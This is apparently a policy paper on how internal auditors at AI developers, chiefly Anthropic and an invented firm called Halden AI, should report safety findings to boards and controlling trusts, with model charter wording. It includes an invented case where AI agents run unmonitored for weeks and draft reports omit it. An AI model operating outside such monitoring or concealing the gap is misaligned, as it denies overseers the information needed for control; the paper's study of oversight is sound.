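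Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the speed-up is observed or expected. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations and overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", whereas METR estimated a speed-up already under way. Both agree that the threshold matters now, but an auditor would want to know when the company's own data first showed signs of acceleration, and who saw those data before the August report went out.

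The public can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic thought the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable and surely right in some cases, but it is also convenient, and outsiders can't tell which redactions it justifies. An internal auditor could take 20 redacted passages and ask a researcher who had no part in the redactions whether each would help a competitor.

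Concern about competitors does not justify withholding evidence from the trustees, because they can sign a confidentiality agreement. The trustees may well have seen everything that METR, an outside research organisation, saw. But if they had only the public risk report, they had a more favourable picture of the monitoring than METR did, even though they can replace a majority of the board.

Internal auditors would still have to follow up on METR's findings, as they would with those of OpenAI's embedded assessors. METR was not responsible for checking whether the directors had read the withheld examples, or for returning in three months to see whether managers had fixed the monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company even if other developers don't, which would create more findings to follow up.

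### Everything to the audit committee

An invented case helps compare the possible reporting lines. Anthropic is about to publish a risk report in which it claims that automatic monitoring covers nearly all the work AI agents do inside the company. Internal auditors check the logs and find that one research team's agents went unmonitored for six weeks. A co-founder approved this because the monitoring slowed an important training run, and the draft report doesn't mention the gap.

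In the simplest arrangement, the auditors would send this and every other finding to the audit committee, which would be their only boss and would control their plan and budget. The committee could insist that the draft be corrected, and the full board could order managers to close the gap. This would require no new legal documents.

The problem is the committee's workload. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure for a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Few accounting systems could grow that fast without trouble. Anthropic has also agreed to cover up to $42 billion in fees for leased chips by issuing notes to Broadcom instead of paying cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt. Google and Amazon are each investors, lenders and suppliers, so somebody has to check that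 the company's dealings with them are fair.

The prospectus also has a note on a change of outside accountant, and management will soon have to make its first formal assessment of financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley. Each is a good reason for the audit committee to have the auditors spend another week on the accounts. Safety could drop off the audit plan as a result, without anyone deciding it was unimportant.

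In the invented case, the auditors might never have checked the monitoring logs. If they had, the finding would have reached the safety and risk committee only through a member the two committees probably share, or because somebody thought to forward it.

### Finance to one committee and safety to another

Anthropic could instead have the auditors take financial findings to the audit committee and safety findings to the safety and risk committee. The auditors would then report the monitoring gap directly to that committee's two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. As a drug company's chief executive, Narasimhan should be used to the idea that the people who run a trial can't be the only ones to check its results. But both men have demanding careers outside Anthropic, and two people are few for a committee that is supposed to oversee all of the company's main risks.

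The division fails for statements that concern both safety and finance. For example, Anthropic stated in a prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. If that statement had been wrong, it would have been a safety problem and a possible breach of securities law, and each committee could have assumed the other was dealing with it. The same could happen with an error in a risk report that investors read before they buy shares. Findings about published safety claims should therefore go to both committees.

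The audit committee should keep the functional reporting line and not share direction of the auditors with the safety and risk committee, for the reasons Bernheim and Whinston give. The safety and risk committee would receive safety findings and propose safety audits, and the audit committee would explain any refusal in writing. Reserving a share of the auditors' hours for safety would keep accounting work from taking up all their time. If 12 auditors work on the plan and the two committees agree to reserve a third of their time, the equivalent of four auditors would work on safety even in a year when the accounts need extra attention.

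This is better than sending everything to the audit committee, but the findings still go no further than the board. In the invented case, Narasimhan and Liddell might accept the co-founder's explanation that the gap was brief and harmless, and let the draft go out unchanged. The trustees would then read an inaccurate report with no reason to question it.

### A direct line to the trustees

The natural objection to telling the trustees is that they can't do anything about a monitoring gap. They can't order anyone to switch the monitors on, and the training run would be over before they could replace a director. The trustees also chose Narasimhan and Liddell for the board, and if those two directors have seen the finding, telling trustees such as Shah and Bernanke may add little.

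The trust's record on vacancies strengthens the objection. Kreps's seat was empty for at least about five months. In October, while it was still vacant, removing a director for ignoring a safety finding would have left two directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, giving the founders' side a majority. The trustees' threat to remove a director is credible only if they have a replacement ready, and finding one takes months.

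But that is also a reason to tell the trustees early. If they learn that a director keeps accepting safety problems without challenge, they can start looking for a successor immediately. Otherwise they will find out when something goes badly wrong, and will have to choose between keeping a director they don't trust and leaving the seat empty.

The power to choose directors is of little use to the trustees if they can't tell whether the directors are doing well. They can hardly rely on the directors to tell them. A director who ignored an auditor's warning is unlikely to say so, and may honestly believe there was nothing to report. One reason for the OpenAI Foundation's committee to receive audit findings directly is that it can order a fix. At Anthropic, the case for direct reporting has to rest on the trustees' need to judge the directors they elected, which is a strong enough reason.

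The trustees can do more than replace directors. They could demand an outside review of the risk report before it came out, which is what the invented case calls for. They could raise the gap with the chief executive, whom they already advise. They also write a closing commentary for the company's annual Public Benefit Report, and could decline to praise monitoring that they knew had failed. They could take any of these steps without a vote of the directors, but would need information that management may not have given them.

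In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks it is still inadequate. Anthropic's executives might tell the trustees about serious problems even without a direct line from internal audit to the trustees. If so, the line would be little burden to them, and it would still be there if less scrupulous people took over.

The line should be narrow, because trustees who received every finding would be swamped. Four kinds of finding seem worth sending to the trustees on the same day as the board's committees:

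- findings about the conduct of a director or co-founder
- serious errors in a risk report or other public safety claim
- cases in which a committee accepted a safety risk over the chief audit executive's objection
- limits that management placed on the auditors' access to safety records.

The monitoring gap qualifies on two grounds. For matters that don't qualify, a quarterly summary and the right to ask for a full report should be enough. The chief audit executive would decide what qualifies and would meet the trustees at least twice a year without directors or managers present. The trustees would also need their own adviser who understands AI safety, whom they would choose and the company would pay.

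The trust should have a say if the audit committee wants to dismiss the chief audit executive, for the same reason as at Halden AI. A power to object within 30 days would suit Anthropic well because the trustees are not the directors who would make the dismissal. They could consider the executive's side without the special delegation that OpenAI's Foundation would need.

Because of the override, it matters where Anthropic writes these arrangements down. A contract between the company and the trust would be safer than a board resolution, but the founders and employees might still get around it by changing the trust itself. That change would need employees' votes, so it would have to be made fairly openly, which gives some protection against an executive who only wants to hide one embarrassing report.

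The balance of power will change when the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The trust will then be the most powerful stockholder by a wide margin, and Anthropic's directors will move to staggered three-year terms. By default, staggered terms remove the trust's right to dismiss its directors without cause. Unless Anthropic's certificate keeps that right, trustees who learned that a director had ignored a warning might have to wait up to three years to replace that director.

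## Writing the audit charter and testing whether it works

If a developer decides to send safety findings to a foundation or trust, its internal audit charter should specify who sends them, how soon, and whether managers can change them first. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal Audit Charter* is a template for any organisation. It assumes a single board, and only the chief audit executive, the board's chair and the chief executive sign it, so a developer with a controlling body has to add to it.

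The template is stricter than the Institute of Internal Auditors' own Standards on pay, because it requires the board to approve pay and not just give its views. It is looser on timing, because it puts "periodically" in brackets wherever the organisation has to decide how often something happens. If that word stays in the charter, trustees could wait a year for a report. A guide from the institute advises replacing it once the organisation has chosen a frequency.

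The model charter wording again uses Halden AI, the invented developer owned by a nonprofit. "The Committee" means Halden's audit committee, and "the Foundation" means the nonprofit that owns Halden. A lawyer would need to tighten any of this wording before a company used it.

### The functional reporting line

Organisations with a parent have answered this question in different ways. Each of Florida's public universities has its own trustees, with a statewide Board of Governors above them. Under the Board's *State University System Chief Audit Executives* (2022), a university's head of audit reports functionally to its trustees. HM Treasury's *Specimen framework document*, a template for companies that the British government owns, lets a company have its own audit committee, but the ministry that owns it must be satisfied that the head of internal audit is competent.

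Other parents keep more control, as the Regents do under the University of California's *Internal Audit Charter* (2026). The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Internal Audit within a Group or Holding Company Structure* (2018) goes further by having the parent bank's head of internal audit decide how to organise the function at the parent and its subsidiaries, after consulting their audit committees.

Central control makes sense when the parent has a large audit department. Halden Foundation has one part-time lawyer, so Halden AI should do as Florida does. A charter that has the auditors report functionally to both bodies invites the conflicting orders that worry economists, though it may sound safer.

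> The chief audit executive reports functionally to the Committee, which approves internal audit's charter, plan and budget, and the chief audit executive's pay. The Foundation has the rights listed in this charter but does not direct the auditors' work.

### Removing the chief audit executive

Giving the Halden Foundation 30 days to object to a dismissal is a compromise between letting the Committee act alone and requiring the Foundation's consent. At the University of California, which requires consent, a campus can demote or dismiss its audit director only if the central audit officer recommends it and both the university's president and the chair of the Regents' audit committee agree. UCSF's *Audit & Advisory Services Mission and Charter* repeats the rule on dismissal for the San Francisco campus, so managers there can't easily claim they didn't know about it.

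A company can easily get around a rule that covers only dismissal by demoting the head of audit, cutting their pay, outsourcing the whole department or leaving the post empty after a resignation. The University of California's rule covers demotion, and the central officer must also agree to each campus director's annual appraisal. In Florida, a university needs the state board's approval to outsource its entire audit function, and must send the board quarterly updates if the top audit job stays vacant for six months. That is a long time for an AI developer, which may release several models in that period.

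The charter also has to allow for a head of audit who really has done something wrong. The Committee should be able to suspend that person immediately, on full pay, while the Foundation considers the case.

> The Committee gives the Foundation 30 days' notice, with reasons, before it dismisses or demotes the chief audit executive, cuts that person's pay or outsources internal audit. The chief audit executive may speak to the Foundation in private during that time. The Committee may go ahead unless the Foundation objects in writing. The Committee appoints an interim chief audit executive within seven days of any vacancy.

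### Adding work to the audit plan

University heads of audit in Florida decide what to audit and how broadly, though the university's president and trustees may request particular audits. At the University of California, the chancellor, who runs the campus, approves its audit plan and so has a say over what the auditors examine there, but the Regents can amend the combined plan for the whole university.

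Halden Foundation would have the right to request audits but not to order them. That right is useful only if refusing a request has consequences. For example, the Foundation could pay an outside firm to do an audit the Committee turned down.

> The Foundation may request an audit at any time. Within 14 days, the Committee agrees or gives written reasons for refusing. If it refuses, the Foundation may hire an outside firm to do the audit, and management gives that firm the same access as internal audit, subject to the same security checks.

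The Foundation should not use the auditors as spare staff. The IIA's template bars them from operational work for the organisation "or its affiliates". Halden AI should keep those words, because a foundation with so few staff will be tempted to borrow an auditor to run its own compliance.

### Reports to the controlling body

Florida's state board gets a copy of every final audit report, each university's audit plan and external quality assessment, and an annual summary by 30 September. Under HM Treasury's less demanding template, the company sends the ministry its audit strategy, plans and an annual report with the head of audit's overall opinion, and shares issues that affect the ministry's own responsibilities.

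Sending every audit report to the parent prevents anyone from choosing what it sees. This works in Florida because the state board has an inspector general's office to read the reports, but Halden Foundation's directors would soon stop opening them. If the directors got only an annual summary, though, they could learn of a broken safety promise eleven months late. Halden AI should send the most serious reports in full and list the others.

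Florida also requires heads of audit to alert the state board when, for example, the university can't remove a restriction on their access, or its leaders choose not to correct proven fraud, waste or mismanagement. Under the Florida Board of Governors' *University System Processes for Complaints of Fraud, Waste, Abuse, or Financial Mismanagement* (2022), the head of audit responds to serious allegations by supplying enough information to show that the trustees are "willing and able" to deal with them. If the information doesn't clearly show this, the state's inspector general begins a preliminary inquiry. An AI developer could usefully borrow this test, because it lets an auditor report that the directors have not yet acted, without accusing them of a cover-up.

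The weak point in both documents is timing. Florida asks for "timely" notice and the Treasury asks for papers "as soon as possible". A nervous executive can use either phrase to justify a delay of several months, so a charter should set the deadline in days.

> On the day a report goes to the Committee, the chief audit executive also sends it in full to the Foundation if it concerns a director's conduct, a broken safety commitment, a restriction on the auditors' access or a safety risk that the Committee has accepted. Each quarter, the chief audit executive sends the Foundation a list of all other reports with a short summary of each, and the Foundation may ask for any of them in full. Managers may attach comments but may not change the text.

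If serious harm could happen before the report is ready, the auditors should send a short warning first. Corrections need to reach the Foundation too. The IIA requires the chief audit executive to send any significant correction to everyone who received the original report.

### Private meetings

The IIA's template entitles the chief audit executive to private meetings with the board but doesn't specify how many. At the University of California, campus audit directors can go directly to the president or the Regents' committee "as circumstances warrant".

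Regularly scheduled private meetings between the auditor and the trustees are better than a right to request one. A request signals that something is wrong, and the chief executive will want to know what it is. If the meetings take place every March and September, nobody outside the room can tell from the timing whether the auditor is reporting a serious problem. The meetings take a few hours a year.

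If some people sit on both bodies, the auditor should be able to meet the others without them.

> The chief audit executive meets the Committee every quarter without management present. Twice a year, the chief audit executive also meets the Foundation's directors, without management or anyone who sits on the company's board. The minutes record the date and attendees. Either side may call an extra meeting without management's permission.

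### Confidentiality

The British Post Office shows what can happen when lawyers control who sees a report. Faulty data from its Horizon accounting software led to the wrongful conviction of 700 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. *The Swift Review* (2022), a working paper on the episode, reports that the government, the Post Office's sole shareholder, asked the incoming chair, Tim Parker, to look into the matter. He commissioned a review from two barristers, Jonathan Swift and Christopher Knight.

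Their 2016 report raised concerns about Horizon. The public inquiry heard that only four copies existed and that neither the board nor the government received one, according to BBC News' *Ex-Post Office chair denies hiding key Horizon report*. Parker denied hiding the report deliberately and said he had followed the advice of the company's lawyers. In October 2020 the ministry's top official, Sarah Munby, wrote to him that it was a mistake not to have let the whole board see the report, though she acknowledged the lawyers' concerns about privilege. Post Office Scandal's *Secret 2016 Post Office Chairman's Report Not Shared With PO Board* quotes her letter.

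This was a barristers' review, not an internal audit, but a developer's lawyers could give the same advice about an audit report. Privilege didn't have to prevent sharing. UKGI (2025), the agency that looks after the British government's shareholdings, describes a protocol under which the Post Office shared its legal advice with the agency while expressly keeping privilege. An American developer can't count on such a protocol after *Pacific Pictures*.

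The charter could let the company's lawyers decide who reads a report, or let the chief audit executive decide after hearing from them. Lawyers are better judges of legal risk, but they usually take instructions from managers, and the safest legal advice is nearly always to show the report to fewer people. The lawyers should be able to remove a paragraph of legal advice but not to withhold the whole report.

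> The Foundation keeps reports confidential and does not trade on them. A lawyer who answers to the Committee may remove legal advice, and the chief audit executive may remove technical details that would help an attacker. The report shows where they removed something and why. Nobody may withhold a whole report to protect part of it.

### When the two bodies disagree

Suppose the auditors report a serious weakness, the Committee decides to accept it and the Foundation objects. In Florida, a state statute reproduced by FindLaw lets the Board of Governors, which sits above each university's trustees, act if it decides that the trustees are unwilling or unable to follow an audit recommendation in time. Halden Foundation, however, can replace directors but can't give managers orders.

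Giving the Foundation the last word would suit its role as guardian of the mission, but would also give it directors' duties in matters it may not understand. If the Committee has the last word, responsibility is clear and decisions are quick, but the Foundation may have to choose between giving in and sacking people. An independent reviewer would give the Foundation another option, and the reviewer's report would help it decide whether to keep the directors.

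> The Committee decides what management must do and gives the Foundation its reasons within 10 days. If the Foundation still disagrees, it may hire an independent reviewer at the company's expense, who reports to both bodies within 30 days. Until then, the company does not extend the disputed release to new users.

The last sentence amounts to a veto of up to 40 days, and Halden AI's directors would probably resist it, especially with a rival about to launch. They might accept it if it applied only to findings the chief audit executive gives the highest rating.

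Halden AI's board can rewrite the charter, so the company should put the same terms in a contract with the Foundation. The Foundation's chair should also sign the charter.

> The Committee may not change the Foundation's rights under this charter without the Foundation's written consent.

### An example with three missing sign-offs

Halden AI requires its head of safety to sign off on every model release. It made 400 releases last year, counting each new version and each extension to new users. The auditors take a random sample of 40 releases and find that 3 (7.5%) had no sign-off.

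The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 20.4%. If the true rate were 1.6%, a sample of 40 would contain three or more failures only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 20.4%, the sample would contain three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The best estimate is therefore that 30 of the 400 releases lacked a sign-off, but the number could plausibly be as low as 6 or as high as 82. (The calculation assumes far more than 400 releases, so the real range is slightly narrower.)

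Even if the auditors had found no failures in 40 releases, the same method would have allowed for a true failure rate of up to 8.8%. The company keeps its sign-offs in a database, so the sensible next step is to check all 400.

Someone who wanted to play the finding down could call it "92.5% compliance" or "three isolated cases" without writing anything false, so it matters how many people can edit the report before an independent reader sees it. Wisconsin School of Business' *internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings* describes research from about a decade ago in which nearly 55% of some 500 North American heads of audit said someone had directed them to omit or modify an important finding at least once. CFO magazine reported on a broader survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals, in which 23% reported similar pressure and 11% preferred not to answer.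 The figures are old, and the higher one covers only heads of audit, who deal with executives directly, but there is no obvious reason to think the pressure has eased.

Suppose the auditors finish their draft on day 0, and managers have 14 days to check the facts. Under a loosely worded charter, the general counsel and the chief executive then review the report, and the company secretary adds it to the papers for the Committee's meeting on day 40. The papers go out a week earlier, so the outside directors first see the report on day 33, after three people have had a chance to edit it.

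If the auditors answer only to the Foundation, the general counsel and the chief executive still review the report before it leaves the company. The Foundation's lawyer then puts it in the papers for the quarterly meeting on day 75. The Foundation's directors are independent, but they can't tell managers to fix anything, so their chair writes to the company's outside directors on day 76. By then, four people could have edited what the outside directors read, namely the general counsel, the chief executive, the Foundation's lawyer and the chair.

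Under a strictly worded charter, the chief audit executive sends the final report, with managers' comments attached, directly to its readers on day 15. If only the Foundation receives it, the Foundation's directors need another week to hold a call and forward the report unchanged.

| Who receives the report | Loose wording | Strict wording |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee only | Day 33, three editors | Day 15, no editors |
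| Foundation only | Day 76, four editors | Day 22, no editors |
| Audit committee, with a direct copy to the Foundation | Day 33, three editors | Day 15, no editors |

The table shows the days on which the report is first read by someone who is independent of management and able to act. The meeting dates are invented, but most other dates would give the same pattern. Changing the wording saves more time than changing the recipient, and sending a copy to the Foundation saves none.

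The Foundation's copy is useful if the Committee reads the report and does nothing. Suppose the Committee decides on day 40 that the missing sign-offs are a paperwork problem. The matter would probably end there if nobody else had the report, but if the Foundation has had the full text since day 15, it can ask for the Committee's reasons and hire a reviewer.

Now suppose the auditors discover that the sign-offs were missing because the Foundation's chair had asked Halden AI's chief executive to hurry the three releases. The chair wanted a hospital programme the Foundation was paying for to start on time. The chair meant well, but should not have interfered with a safety check.

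The charter under which the auditors answer only to the Foundation now fails. Their report goes to the Foundation's board, but the chair controls the agenda, so the other four directors may never see it. The board also sets the auditors' budget and decides whether they keep their jobs. As at the National Rifle Association, the only remaining check would be an outsider such as the state attorney general.

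If only the audit committee receives the report, the company can at least restore the control. The three outside directors can insist on the sign-offs and tell the chief executive to refuse such requests. They can do nothing about the Foundation's chair, who may be able to persuade the Foundation to replace them.

A copy to the Foundation would reach the people who can deal with the chair, but it has to go to the other four directors, because sending it to the chair would mainly serve as a warning. Florida has a similar rule for complaints about a university's trustees. The chair of the trustees normally reviews such a complaint with the chair of the state board, but if it concerns the chair of the trustees, the head of their audit committee takes the chair's place. The person under investigation has 20 working days to respond to the report, and the final version includes the response. At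 the University of California, audits of the president's office go only to the Regents.

> No one may edit, vote on or receive an advance copy of a report about their own conduct. The chief audit executive sends the report to the other members of that person's board and to the other body. The person may reply in writing, and the reply goes to the same readers.

### Signs that the arrangement exists only on paper

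A company can have all of these clauses and ignore them. An assessor with access to the company can check whether it follows them by requesting a fairly short list of documents. Journalists, investors and other outsiders can check much less.

| Warning sign | What to request | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Audits cover only finance | Audit charter and the last two audit plans, with hours | The audit committee's charter, which listed companies usually publish |
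| Managers rewrite the summaries | Every draft of recent serious findings, with the names of those who changed them | Nothing |
| No private meetings take place | Calendars and minutes | How often the committee met, but seldom whether the auditors saw it alone |
| Shared directors are the only channel to the controlling body | Distribution lists for audit reports | Which people sit on both bodies |
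| Agreed fixes are overdue | The list of agreed actions, with original deadlines | Nothing, unless a regulator or court publishes it |
| Heads of audit leave without explanation | Names and dates of everyone who has held the job, and any notices to the controlling body | Sometimes the dates, from professional profiles |

A charter limited to finance doesn't necessarily break the IIA's Standards, which allow an organisation to restrict the scope of internal audit. A focus on finance is harder to spot when the charter covers the whole company but the audit plan gives, say, 95% of the auditors' hours to accounting, so the plans are worth requesting too.

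Shared directors can pass on only what they have seen. The British government had its own director on the Post Office's board from April 2012, according to UKGI (2022). This did not help with the Swift report four years later, because it never went to the board.

The completion rate for agreed fixes can be high even when important ones are overdue. A company that has completed 27 of 30 fixes has a rate of 90%, even if the three unfinished ones all concern the security of its model weights. Managers can also keep a fix from looking late by moving its deadline, so the assessor should ask for the original date. The IIA requires auditors to get an explanation when managers miss a deadline, so missing explanations suggest that nobody has been following up. The chief audit executive also has to decide whether a delay means that managers have accepted too much risk.

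A company normally has to announce when its chief financial officer leaves, but not when its head of internal audit does. One departure may mean only that someone got a better job, but three in four years would justify calling the people who left. Starting with financial audits may also be reasonable for a young company that is about to list its shares. These signs are more worrying together, for example when a head of audit leaves soon after a safety audit is dropped from the plan.

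The assessor should also request the chief audit executive's yearly statement on independence, the complete external quality assessment, and any table showing who receives which reports and how often. A company that can't produce such a table may be relying on habit to decide who receives reports and when.

Developers could make outsiders' work easier by publishing the audit charter, as the University of California does. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires public bodies to point out, explain and justify any departure from the standard template for their founding agreements in a "comply or explain" table. An AI developer could publish such a table comparing its charter with the IIA's template. Readers could then see at once if, for instance, the chief executive set the head of audit's pay.

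An assessor with time for only one test should trace the last three serious findings from first draft to final reader, recording every date and every change. If there have been no serious findings, which would be surprising at a frontier developer, the chief audit executive can send the trustees a report clearly marked as a test and time their reply.
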